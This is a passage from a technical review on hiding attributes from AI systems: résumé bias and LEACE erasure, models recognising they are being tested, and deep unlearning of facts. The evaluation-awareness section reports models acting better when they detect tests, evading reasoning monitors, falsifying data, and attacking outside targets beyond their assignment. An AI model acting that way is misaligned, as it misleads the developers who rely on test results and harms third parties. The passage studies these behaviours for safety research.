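Removing an attribute also leaves everything else that correlates with it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this on résumés for jobs in Singapore that had no names but kept details such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work. The 18 models could identify applicants' ethnicity and gender well from these details, and favored résumés with details associated with Chinese and White men. Asking the models to explain their choices sometimes made the bias worse.

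An edit inside the model can counter some proxies for race that remain in an anonymized résumé. Karvonen and Marks removed applicants' names and added an affiliation with either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored applicants from the Black colleges. The same edit greatly reduced this bias, even though they had derived the race direction from other texts that never used colleges as a clue. The models had apparently inferred race from the college, and the edit removed that inference. It wouldn't help with a proxy that affects the decision without leading the model to represent race.

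An attribute can also be hidden in a dataset as a whole but detectable within subgroups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied a hospital that wants to share data derived from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Tubes and collapsed lungs are closely related, since 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After the data was edited with LEACE, a classifier that saw only the edited data was worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still pick out those with a tube.

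### The cost when groups differ

Hiding a group has an unavoidable cost if the groups really differ in whatever the system is trying to predict. Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon proved this in 2019. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no predictions that carry no information about which of two groups a person belongs to. If *p* is a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members for whom the right answer is yes, then

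error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

If a system's predictions reveal nothing about group membership, it must predict yes for the same share *s* of each group. Its error rate for a group with base rate *p* is then at least |p − s|. Whatever *s* is, its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the difference between them, so the sum of the two groups' error rates is also at least that difference.

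Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified for a job, and 30 of 100 in group B. If the system accepts 40 from each group, it has to reject at least 10 qualified applicants from A and accept at least 10 unqualified ones from B, so the error rate is at least 10% in each group. If it accepts 50 from each, it can avoid errors in A but makes at least 20 in B. As long as the system accepts equal numbers from each group, the employer can choose how the errors are divided between the groups, but the two error rates will add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between the base rates.

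A perfect system would accept 50 applicants from A and 30 from B, and its decisions would reveal some information about each applicant's group. An accepted applicant would have a 62.5% chance of being from A. Someone who saw only the decisions could guess the right group 60% of the time, compared with 50% without them. The skin cream advice involves the same conflict.

The bound is a minimum, and many systems are already well above it. If a system misjudges 15% of each group, its error rates add up to 30 points, so the bound doesn't establish that hiding the group would cause more mistakes.

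A related conflict arises with LEACE. Suppose a scoring system gives qualified applicants 10 points more than unqualified ones, in both groups. Group A's average is then 2 points higher than group B's, because the share of qualified members is 20 percentage points higher in A. To make the averages equal, the eraser has to lower everyone in A by 2 points relative to B. A qualified applicant from A then scores 2 points less than an equally qualified one from B, so among qualified applicants the score reveals the group. A linear eraser can hide the group overall or among people with the same qualifications, but He and colleagues proved that whenever the attribute is correlated with the task, it can't do both and still keep linear information about who is qualified.

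A proposed eraser hides the attribute only among people with the same answer to the permitted question. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, and classifiers were about as poor at detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis as they were after LEACE. But the shared data still reveals whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube.

If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and requires no loss of accuracy. A perfectly accurate system would then accept the same share of each group, so its decisions would reveal nothing about who belongs to which. The base rates also come from the data. If past employers wrongly marked qualified Black applicants as unqualified, part of the apparent loss of accuracy from hiding race is only a failure to reproduce their mistakes.

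In Hofmann and colleagues' paired tweets, both versions have the same meaning, so the correct judgment is the same for both and the base rates are equal. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a model to judge less accurately if it ignored the dialect. Some methods of making a model ignore dialect can still harm it. For example, Karvonen and Marks's edit lowered the MMLU score of one version of Gemma 3 by nearly 4 points.

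## A model's recognition that it is being tested

Models also draw conclusions about their own situation, for example that a conversation is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Tests contain many clues, such as multiple-choice options, a company that doesn't exist, or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave.

Developers run tests to learn how a model will behave when people use it. If the model behaves better once it has recognized a test, the results are misleadingly good. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's new model in 2025 called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well after recognizing a test. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of testing has already influenced alignment test results. Heidari and colleagues recount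 that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

The shop in the pregnancy example wanted to keep a conclusion from its customer, whereas a developer running a test would be glad to read that the model has noticed the test. The developer's aim is to stop that conclusion from affecting what the model does.

### Three responses

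A developer could train the model not to mention testing. This output-level suppression makes matters worse, because developers count such mentions to judge how far they can trust a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It brought up testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11%. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen. The question may itself have led Opus 4.6 to look for clues, so its answers don't prove that it had noticed them earlier.

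Stopping a reasoning model from stating that it is being tested can also change its behavior, because the written chain of thought feeds into the answer. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research describes an experiment in which covert behavior increased when researchers removed reasoning about evaluation from a model's chain of thought. However, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found that adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

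A second option is to use steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. This comes closer to removing the model's ability to make the inference, but the clues stay in the prompt, as the mention of miso soup did when Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models toward "no information". The model can therefore infer again that it is being tested.

The third option is to make a test so realistic that it contains no clues that it is a test. Like removing the clues from a post before publishing it, this makes the model unable to infer the answer, but only for that text.

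### Representing a test, mentioning it and being steered

Heidari and colleagues checked whether six open-weight models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use, whether they mention being tested, and whether steering changes how often they mention it. The models had 7 to 49 billion parameters and came from the Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Nemotron families.

The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested it on real conversations with ChatGPT and on prompts from MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe distinguished them correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by chance. It did worse than chance at several layers of the Olmo models. The ChatGPT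 and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length, so the probe may be responding partly to those differences, even though the prompts within each of the 16 pairs did not differ in these ways.

The models rarely mentioned testing. GPT-5.4 rated three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test), with 1 meaning weak or ambiguous signs. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and at most 0.2% scored above 1.

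The probe also did not predict which outputs would contain those signs. Its correlation with the ratings was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and the mutual information was below 0.06 bits. Random directions did about as well. Heidari and colleagues take this as evidence that representation and verbalization are separate, but the comparison limited how well the probe could do. All 1,000 prompts were test prompts, so the probe had to rank them against one another, and the outputs varied little in whether they showed signs of awareness. Even for Olmo 3 32B, which showed such signs most often, there were only about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about whether an output contained any.

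Steering had a clearer effect. The researchers pushed the activations of four models toward the "evaluator" side while the models answered. On the three-point scale, the average rating rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3 8B, 0.7 for Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 for Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3 32B responded erratically and produced nothing at many settings. The pushes were large, up to the average length of the activations. The direction also comes from prompts about evaluators, so a strong push may just make a model talk about evaluators.

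The ratings were already close to zero, so steering in the opposite direction, toward "real user", did not consistently lower them. The experiment therefore shows that steering can make a model mention testing, but not that it can stop a model from recognizing a test. It also measured only what the models wrote about testing, not whether they behaved worse.

Olmo's developers publish the model at each stage of its training, so Heidari and colleagues could trace where the awareness came from. The model could already distinguish tests from ordinary use after its initial training on text, before anyone had trained it to be an assistant. The next stage, fine-tuning on example answers, sharpened the distinction and changed its direction in the activations. That direction then stayed almost the same through the later stages. Signs of awareness in the output also became more common at this stage,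 rising from 0.9% to 3.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, and reached 6.1% after training for reasoning. The effect of steering grew over the stages in the smaller model, but in the larger one it was strongest before fine-tuning.

### A symbol in place of a statement

Researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test to check whether a detector can find awareness that the model doesn't state. Asking the model changes the conversation, and knowing that a prompt came from a test isn't enough, because the model may take it for an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues define unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but doesn't cause the model to acknowledge the test in words. They trained a model to reveal this state in another way.

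The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned the habit, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test, so they trained it further on examples in which another model had deleted such passages from the reasoning but the answers kept the symbol. This slightly lowered the model's scores on ability tests and made its outputs much shorter.

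The researchers then told the model that it was an X100. The table shows the share of answers that contained the symbol under various conditions.

| Prompts | No further information | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered toward "real user" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0% | 0.2% |
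| Scenarios for measuring awareness (EvalAwareBench) | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

For 34.5% of the general-knowledge questions, the original model's reasoning included a statement that it was facing a test question. After retraining, this fell to 17%, although the symbol appeared in almost every answer. The training thus removed about half of the statements and left the recognition in place. This doesn't show that ordinary training would do the same, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to keep using the symbol.

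Steering had much less effect than a plain denial when the clues were obvious. The researchers used a direction built from the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues' probe, at strengths chosen to avoid harming performance. Steering nearly eliminated the symbol on harmful requests, where it was already rare, but left it in nine out of ten answers to general-knowledge questions. A sentence stating that the conversation was not an evaluation worked everywhere. That sentence may not have changed what the model recognized, though, since the fictional X100 rule depends on whether the model is being evaluated and the prompt had just supplied the answer.

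The symbol is a better sign of some kinds of awareness than others. It appeared most on the kinds of questions that the original model had identified as test questions. It did not track the original model's suspicions that someone was testing its intentions, as with a harmful request, and those cases matter most for safety. In tests where the model acted as an agent with tools, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3% of answers, even when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated.

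Donnelly and colleagues used these labels to test three kinds of detectors on the model's activations before the symbol appeared: a set of ten probes; the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words toward which an activation is pushing the output; and the Activation Oracle, the language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The detectors worked best just before the model began to reason. At that point, given one answer with the symbol and one without, the best probe would identify the one with the symbol 66% of the time, the best version of the Jacobian Lens 72% and the best version of the oracle 63%. These figures are medians over four sets of prompts, and they somewhat overstate the methods' performance because each comes from the best of many variants.

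The probe built from the 16 pairs scored 49%, no better than guessing, even though pushing along the same direction had changed how often the symbol appeared. Heidari and colleagues saw the same combination. A direction that can change a model's output may therefore still be useless for telling what the model has recognized on a particular prompt.

Flaws in the detectors may not fully explain their poor results. The researchers built them on the original model so that they could not simply learn what the symbol meant, but the fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents tests. The symbol may also partly reflect the format of a question, in which case a detector of genuine awareness should fail to predict it. But a developer's task would be harder because there would be no symbol to check against, so these methods can't yet show that a silent model is unaware of being tested.

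### Suppressing the recognition in Claude

Anthropic tried the second response on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations that had grown stronger during training, including ones for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". These were active while the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them by steering, the model mentioned testing far less and in some cases misbehaved more often.

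The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing accounted for only part of the improvement. Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to fool anyone and suspects that recognizing a test made the model's ethical principles more salient. Even under this harmless explanation, the test results would overstate how well aligned the model is.

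The increase in misbehavior may also have come from side effects of steering. A model presumably uses its representation of "fake or suspicious content" to notice fraudulent invoices as well as tests. Without it, a model might misbehave in a test because it had become less wary in general, not because it believed the scenario was real. Steering can also damage a model outright, as the empty outputs from Qwen3 32B show. To rule out these explanations, researchers can compare the results with those of equally strong steering in random directions. They can also check that the original steered model still does well on ordinary tasks and still spots scams.

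Other ways of changing what a model believes about its situation have different side effects, so comparing them is useful. As Donnelly and colleagues recount, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add certain optional notes to its computer code only during evaluations. Steering the model toward believing it was deployed made it add fewer notes, and the researchers knew to expect this because they had trained the behavior themselves. Hobbhahn's example involved deleting sentences from the reasoning without altering the activations.

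The simplest method is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. The line might also work as a warning that someone is watching, whatever the model already believed. Still, a drop that large is hard to attribute to a damaged model, and it supports the view that awareness of testing was affecting behavior in Sonnet 4.5 as well.

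### Taking the clues out of the test

Anthropic has also tried to make its tests more realistic. In its tool Petri, one AI model plays the people and systems that another model interacts with. The researchers rewrote test scenarios to be more plausible and added a classifier that checks for realism. Both changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness across ten models. The judges could count only signs that appeared in the transcripts, which is normally a weak measure. But the tested models were unchanged, so the drop can't have come from training them not to mention that they were being tested.

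Some clues are hard to remove because the test depends on them. A test for blackmail needs both a reason and an opportunity for blackmail, and a capable model may treat the coincidence as a sign of a test. OpenAI avoids this by replaying real work. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model continue each one while another model simulated the tools' responses. The method needs many tasks because serious misbehavior is rare in ordinary work. Monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for it 34 times and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times.

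Even here, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This rules out stated awareness as the explanation for the improvement, but the model could have been aware without saying so. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct check of realism. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each simulated continuation with the real one and mistook the simulated one for real 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is fairly good evidence of realism, although GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and might notice clues that Sol missed.

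Apollo Research tested the same model with the clues still present. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehavior to be weak evidence either way.

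According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This evasion makes evaluation awareness harder to measure, because developers look for it mainly in the model's reasoning.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond its assignment and attacked outside targets, such as open-source projects. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted errors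 in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has recognized a simulation, these results overstate the danger.

The institute didn't find that explanation reassuring, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated and then gone beyond their assignments. More realistic tests don't prevent this mistake and may even encourage it, since a model that has learned to expect convincing simulations has less reason to treat a real system as real.

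## Deleted facts that follow from facts left in place

When developers delete a fact from a model by unlearning, they may not know which remaining facts would let someone work it out again. They can't read through the model's weights the way they could read through a whole test to remove clues.

Suppose a model has learned three facts about an invented family: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. If the developer deletes only the first fact, anyone who asks the model about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father can still conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to define what a complete deletion requires.

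### What a complete deletion requires

Wu and colleagues write a fact as two things and the relation between them, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt). A knowledge base, *K*, is a set of facts, in this case those the model knows. A rule states that some facts together imply another. The rule in the example is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The deductive closure of a set of facts *K* under a set of rules *R*, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in *K* and every fact that can be derived from them using the rules, in one or more steps. An example of a rule is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child.

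Now suppose that an unlearning method removes a set of facts, *U*, in order to delete a target fact, *k*. The unlearning is deep if the target no longer follows from what is left:

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

It is superficial if the target itself is gone but still follows from the remaining facts.

A minimal set, *U\**, is a set of facts whose removal achieves deep unlearning, but if the developer kept any one of them, the target would follow again. The example has two minimal sets, each made up of the target and either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father.

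Recall measures how much of a minimal set the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest score. Accuracy measures how many of the facts outside that set the model has kept:

recall = max |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

accuracy = |(K \ U\*) \ U| / |K \ U\*|

| Facts deleted | Does the target still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| The target and Camila's husband | No | 1 | 1 |
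| All three | No | 1 | 0 |

The second row has perfect scores even though the model has lost a harmless fact about Camila's marriage. Accuracy excludes the minimal set, so it counts only unnecessary losses and understates how much users lose from the deletion.

If recall is below 1, the target still follows from the facts that are left, because any set of deletions that blocks every deduction must contain a whole minimal set.

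### Deleting one family relation

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people in four generations, with 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about how family relations imply one another. They used an invented family partly because real databases have gaps. For example, a database might list one country as another's neighbor but not the reverse.

They taught these facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-1.5, GPT2-XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then tried to delete each of 55 family relations separately, using four methods:

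- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the target, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it.
- Negative preference optimization also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model drifts from the original.
- The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Who's Harry Potter, named after an early attempt to make a model forget the novels, also overtrains a copy, then lowers the probability of the words that the copy favors.

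Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little other damage. Deep unlearning was much harder, because deleting one family relation could require removing more than ten facts. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for any model. When recall was at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2, which means that deleting one fact also removed an average of 23% of the facts the model should have kept. Who's Harry Potter never exceeded an average accuracy of 0.21.

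Facts that resembled the target were lost most often. At that level of recall, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts after gradient ascent, but only about 60% of the family relations.

The 0.8 threshold is also generous, because the target can still be deduced at a recall of 0.8. The true recall may be somewhat higher than reported, because finding the best minimal set can take too long and the researchers compared each method with a sample of minimal sets instead.

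These four models are now old and small, and the larger ones did better. But deleting only the target fact still often leaves it deducible in much newer and larger models. Researchers have since developed methods that take the supporting facts into account.

### Facts that make another fact likely

The rule about Camila isn't strictly valid, because Xavier could have had Wyatt with someone else. Many real inferences are like this. Someone who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions is probably the chief executive, though none of these facts proves it.

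In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the fixed rules with a judge, the language model o4-mini. They took 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts, following chains of up to three, and collected those it confirmed with enough confidence. The judge saw only the collected facts and rated from 0 to 5 how firmly the target followed from them. The effectiveness score is the average proportional drop in this rating, so 1 means the judge could no longer infer the target and 0 means nothing changed.

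Compared with checking the target alone, including the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most tests and by more than 30% in over half. In one case, a model's confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto had fallen sharply. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred from this that the firm had created it. These facts suggest that conclusion but don't prove it, since an architect can be known for working with a company without having designed all its buildings.

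Negative preference optimization on Llama scored 0.585, the best among the methods that left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighboring facts unchanged. Some methods scored above 0.9, but they changed many more of those answers, and one left only 17.5% unchanged.

The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets. The judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps, and the students sometimes missed lines of inference when they had 50 to 100 facts to read. A more patient reader might therefore infer more than either did.

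### Cutting every route

A developer has to find the facts that support the target, then choose which of them to delete. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) automated both steps in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. Their program asks the model about the target's subject, then keeps asking about the people and things the model mentions until it reaches the other end of the target fact. It also uses the Jacobian Lens to find names that the model's activations point to but its answers omit. A language model then discards any chains of facts that don't support the target.

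Finally, the program finds a minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining route to the target. The cost of deleting a fact *t* is *u(t)*, the model's confidence in it, so the program chooses the cut *C* with the smallest total:

C\* = argmin Σ u(t), summed over the facts t in C

The researchers tested this on relations between Harry Potter characters, using two models much larger than Wu and colleagues' and the 100 best-supported facts for each model. The table shows results for negative preference optimization with extra training on facts to keep. The first score measures how much unlearning weakened the routes to the targets, and a score of 1 means it broke all of them.

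| Model | Facts deleted | Routes weakened | Neighboring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

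On Qwen, the minimum cut produced slightly less forgetting than deleting every supporting fact, but it avoided most of the damage. It worked less well on Gemma, where the routes to the deleted fact kept much of their strength. But deleting every supporting fact from Gemma was worse. With two of the five methods tested, it changed every neighboring answer and reduced the model's score on a reasoning test to zero.

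A cut can only break routes that the search has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, about half as many as the 2,794 in a reference graph that the researchers built from the books. On Qwen, it found 2,618, compared with 3,197. The average score across the five methods also fell as the researchers deleted more targets from Qwen, from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, perhaps partly because the search found a smaller share of the routes to the additional targets.

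Even with a perfect search, deleting some facts requires deleting many others. Wang and colleagues give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, who are siblings in a family of nine. Suppose that a model knows how every pair of Weasleys is related, and that losing any one fact is as bad as losing any other. After the developer deletes the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the model can still infer it by seven separate routes, one through each of the other Weasleys. For example, Ron's brother is Fred, and Fred's sister is Ginny. The smallest set of deletions that blocks every route contains seven more facts, either all of Ron's remaining family ties or all of Ginny's, so the model can no longer name the parents of one of them.

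When all facts are equally valuable, the smallest number that must be removed to block every route to a deleted fact equals the largest number of routes that have no fact in common (Menger's theorem in graph theory). A fact that follows from little else can therefore be deleted with little other loss, but deleting one that follows from many useful facts in different ways means deleting some of those facts too.

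### Whether the model makes the deduction

A person who reads a model's answers may deduce a fact that the model never deduces. Wu et al., Wei et al. and Wang et al. all measure what someone could deduce from the facts the model retains. This is the right test for privacy, because an investigator can collect the premises one at a time and combine them without the model's help. But if the concern is that the model will use the deleted fact in its own answers or decisions, testers need to check what the model itself can infer.

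Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) test the model's own answers in *GONE*. They delete facts taken from Wikidata, then ask about them directly, in paraphrase, backward (from the answer to the subject), and through questions that need two or three steps. Each score is 1 minus the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so 1 means no overlap.

They also propose a method that suppresses the target while training the model to keep its answers to ten related questions. On Llama 3 8B, this method scored 1.00 on direct and multi-step questions and 0.73 on backward ones. Negative preference optimization scored 0.64 on direct questions, 0.41 on multi-step ones and 0.21 on backward ones. On Mistral 7B, the new method again scored 1.00 on direct and multi-step questions, but 0.56 on backward ones.

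The near-perfect multi-step score is less impressive for Mistral, which often got those questions wrong even before unlearning, when it scored 0.58. The test also can't rule out that a reader could deduce the target. The method protects facts closely connected with the target, and some of these could be the premises a reader needs.

How well a model seems to have forgotten a fact also depends on the kind of reasoning a question requires. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds, including following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives and reasoning backward from a consequence that turns out to be false. On Llama 3.1 8B, the task vector method removed 59% of the model's original accuracy on direct questions and 64% on chains, but only 28% on backward reasoning. Another method raised accuracy on backward reasoning by 44%.

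Some of these questions test the reverse of Wu and colleagues' problem. The researchers delete a premise, such as the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, then ask on which continent he held citizenship. If the model answers "Europe", it may have retained the fact about France, learned the continent separately, or guessed it from his name.

Language models can also know two facts and fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model may retrieve the connecting fact but not use it in its later layers. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a standard model trained on invented facts answered almost no two-step questions when the connecting person or thing had not appeared in any two-step training example. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models with 8 billion parameters three birth years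 and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. When asked for a birth year that required combining two of these, the best models were right about half the time, against 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

These results come from models trained from scratch for controlled experiments, so they don't carry over to the strongest current models. A reasoning model can write down both premises before combining them, which makes the task easier. A developer therefore shouldn't count a failure to combine two facts as deletion of the conclusion, because the premises are still in the model. A more capable version of the model, or a user who asks for each premise separately, may complete the deduction.

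### Telling a deleted fact from an obscured one

All of these studies rely on researchers being able to tell whether a model still knows a particular fact. A wrong answer doesn't settle this, because some unlearning methods teach the model false facts that compete with the true one. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, call this obfuscation. They count a fact as unlearned only if the model is about as uncertain of the answer as one that never saw the fact in training:

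H(answer | question, after unlearning) ≈ H(answer | question, never trained on the fact)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Obfuscation shifts probability from the true answer to a few false ones, so the model should still be less uncertain than one that never learned the fact.

To tell the two apart, the researchers ask about the same fact in three ways. For example, the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. Asked where he was born, an obfuscated model may well name the wrong city, while a model without the fact should answer that it doesn't know. A yes-or-no question about Rantzau directly tests the link between Wattenbach and his birthplace. A multiple-choice question excludes most of the false answers the model has learned, which may make the right one the most likely again.

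Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with these questions after trying to delete its information about ten people, two at a time. One method, obfuscation, trained the model on other people's life stories with the target's name inserted. The other, which they developed, trained it to assign equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the person.

| Result | Original model | Obfuscation | Equal-probability training |
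|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Answers yes when the suggested fact is true | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Answers yes when it is false | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |
| Picks the right option out of five | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Uncertainty over the five options (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The obfuscated model outputs "yes" to any suggestion about the person, so that answer doesn't indicate whether the suggestion is true. But when given options, it picks the right one nearly twice as often as chance, which shows that obfuscation only partly hid the facts.

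Equal-probability training looks much more like deletion, although two of its best results are not independent evidence, because the model was trained on multiple-choice questions and the researchers adjusted the training strength until it refused open requests. The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test because they use a different format. On these, the model still answers yes more often to true suggestions than to false ones. This could be a remaining trace of the facts, or a reasonable guess based on names that suggest a nationality. Only 23 questions had a true suggestion, which is too few to tell.

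Both methods also damaged related knowledge. On multiple-choice questions based on the same Wikipedia articles but not about the person's own details, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% after obfuscation and to 63% after equal-probability training. When asked where Rantzau is, the obfuscated model placed it in New York State. Sun and colleagues see no sharp boundary between the two methods, because a model that learned enough false answers would end up equally uncertain about all of them.

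*Distinguishable Deletion* combines deletion with refusal. Many deletion methods leave the model producing gibberish or inventing an answer, while a refusal filter alone leaves the knowledge in the weights. The paper's method first trains the model toward the "unknown" state on the facts to be deleted. It then computes a number called free energy from the model's scores for possible next words:

E = −T log Σ exp(z_v / T)

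where *z_v* is the score for word *v* and *T* is a constant. The method treats high energy as a sign that the model has no answer available, and replaces such answers with a refusal. An ordinary filter refuses when it detects a forbidden subject, whereas this one refuses when the model appears to know nothing about it.

In a test on invented authors with Llama 3.1 8B, the method recognized every question about a deleted fact, even in prompts designed to get around refusals. Its score for retained knowledge barely changed, from 7.46 to 7.43. Other measures, such as how easily the deleted text could be extracted, also improved greatly, which supports the claim that training removed more than the wording of answers.

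However, a model can have high energy without being uncertain. Suppose *T* is 1 and there are only two possible words, with scores of 5 and 1. Lowering both scores by 2 raises the energy from about −5.02 to −3.02 but leaves the probabilities at 98% and 2%. A model could therefore cross the refusal threshold while strongly preferring the right answer. Refusing only on deleted facts also reveals which facts the developer deleted, so an investigator can look for the premises they follow from.

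Testers can look inside the model instead. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a different paper from Wei and colleagues', argues that silencing an output and erasing the internal representation depend on different parts of a model, so success at one doesn't guarantee the other. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They took the original model's internal features for a deleted category, such as birds, and used them to adjust the unlearned model's activations. If the unlearned model then recognized birds again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the category.

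Most methods failed this test in at least some layers, and for two of them accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100%. A model that was close to a control also failed. It had been retrained without bird pictures, starting from a general-purpose image model, and its accuracy rose from 0% to between 96% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from the earlier general training. The adjustment may also have supplied some of the missing information, since it moved each feature ten times as far as needed to match the original model.

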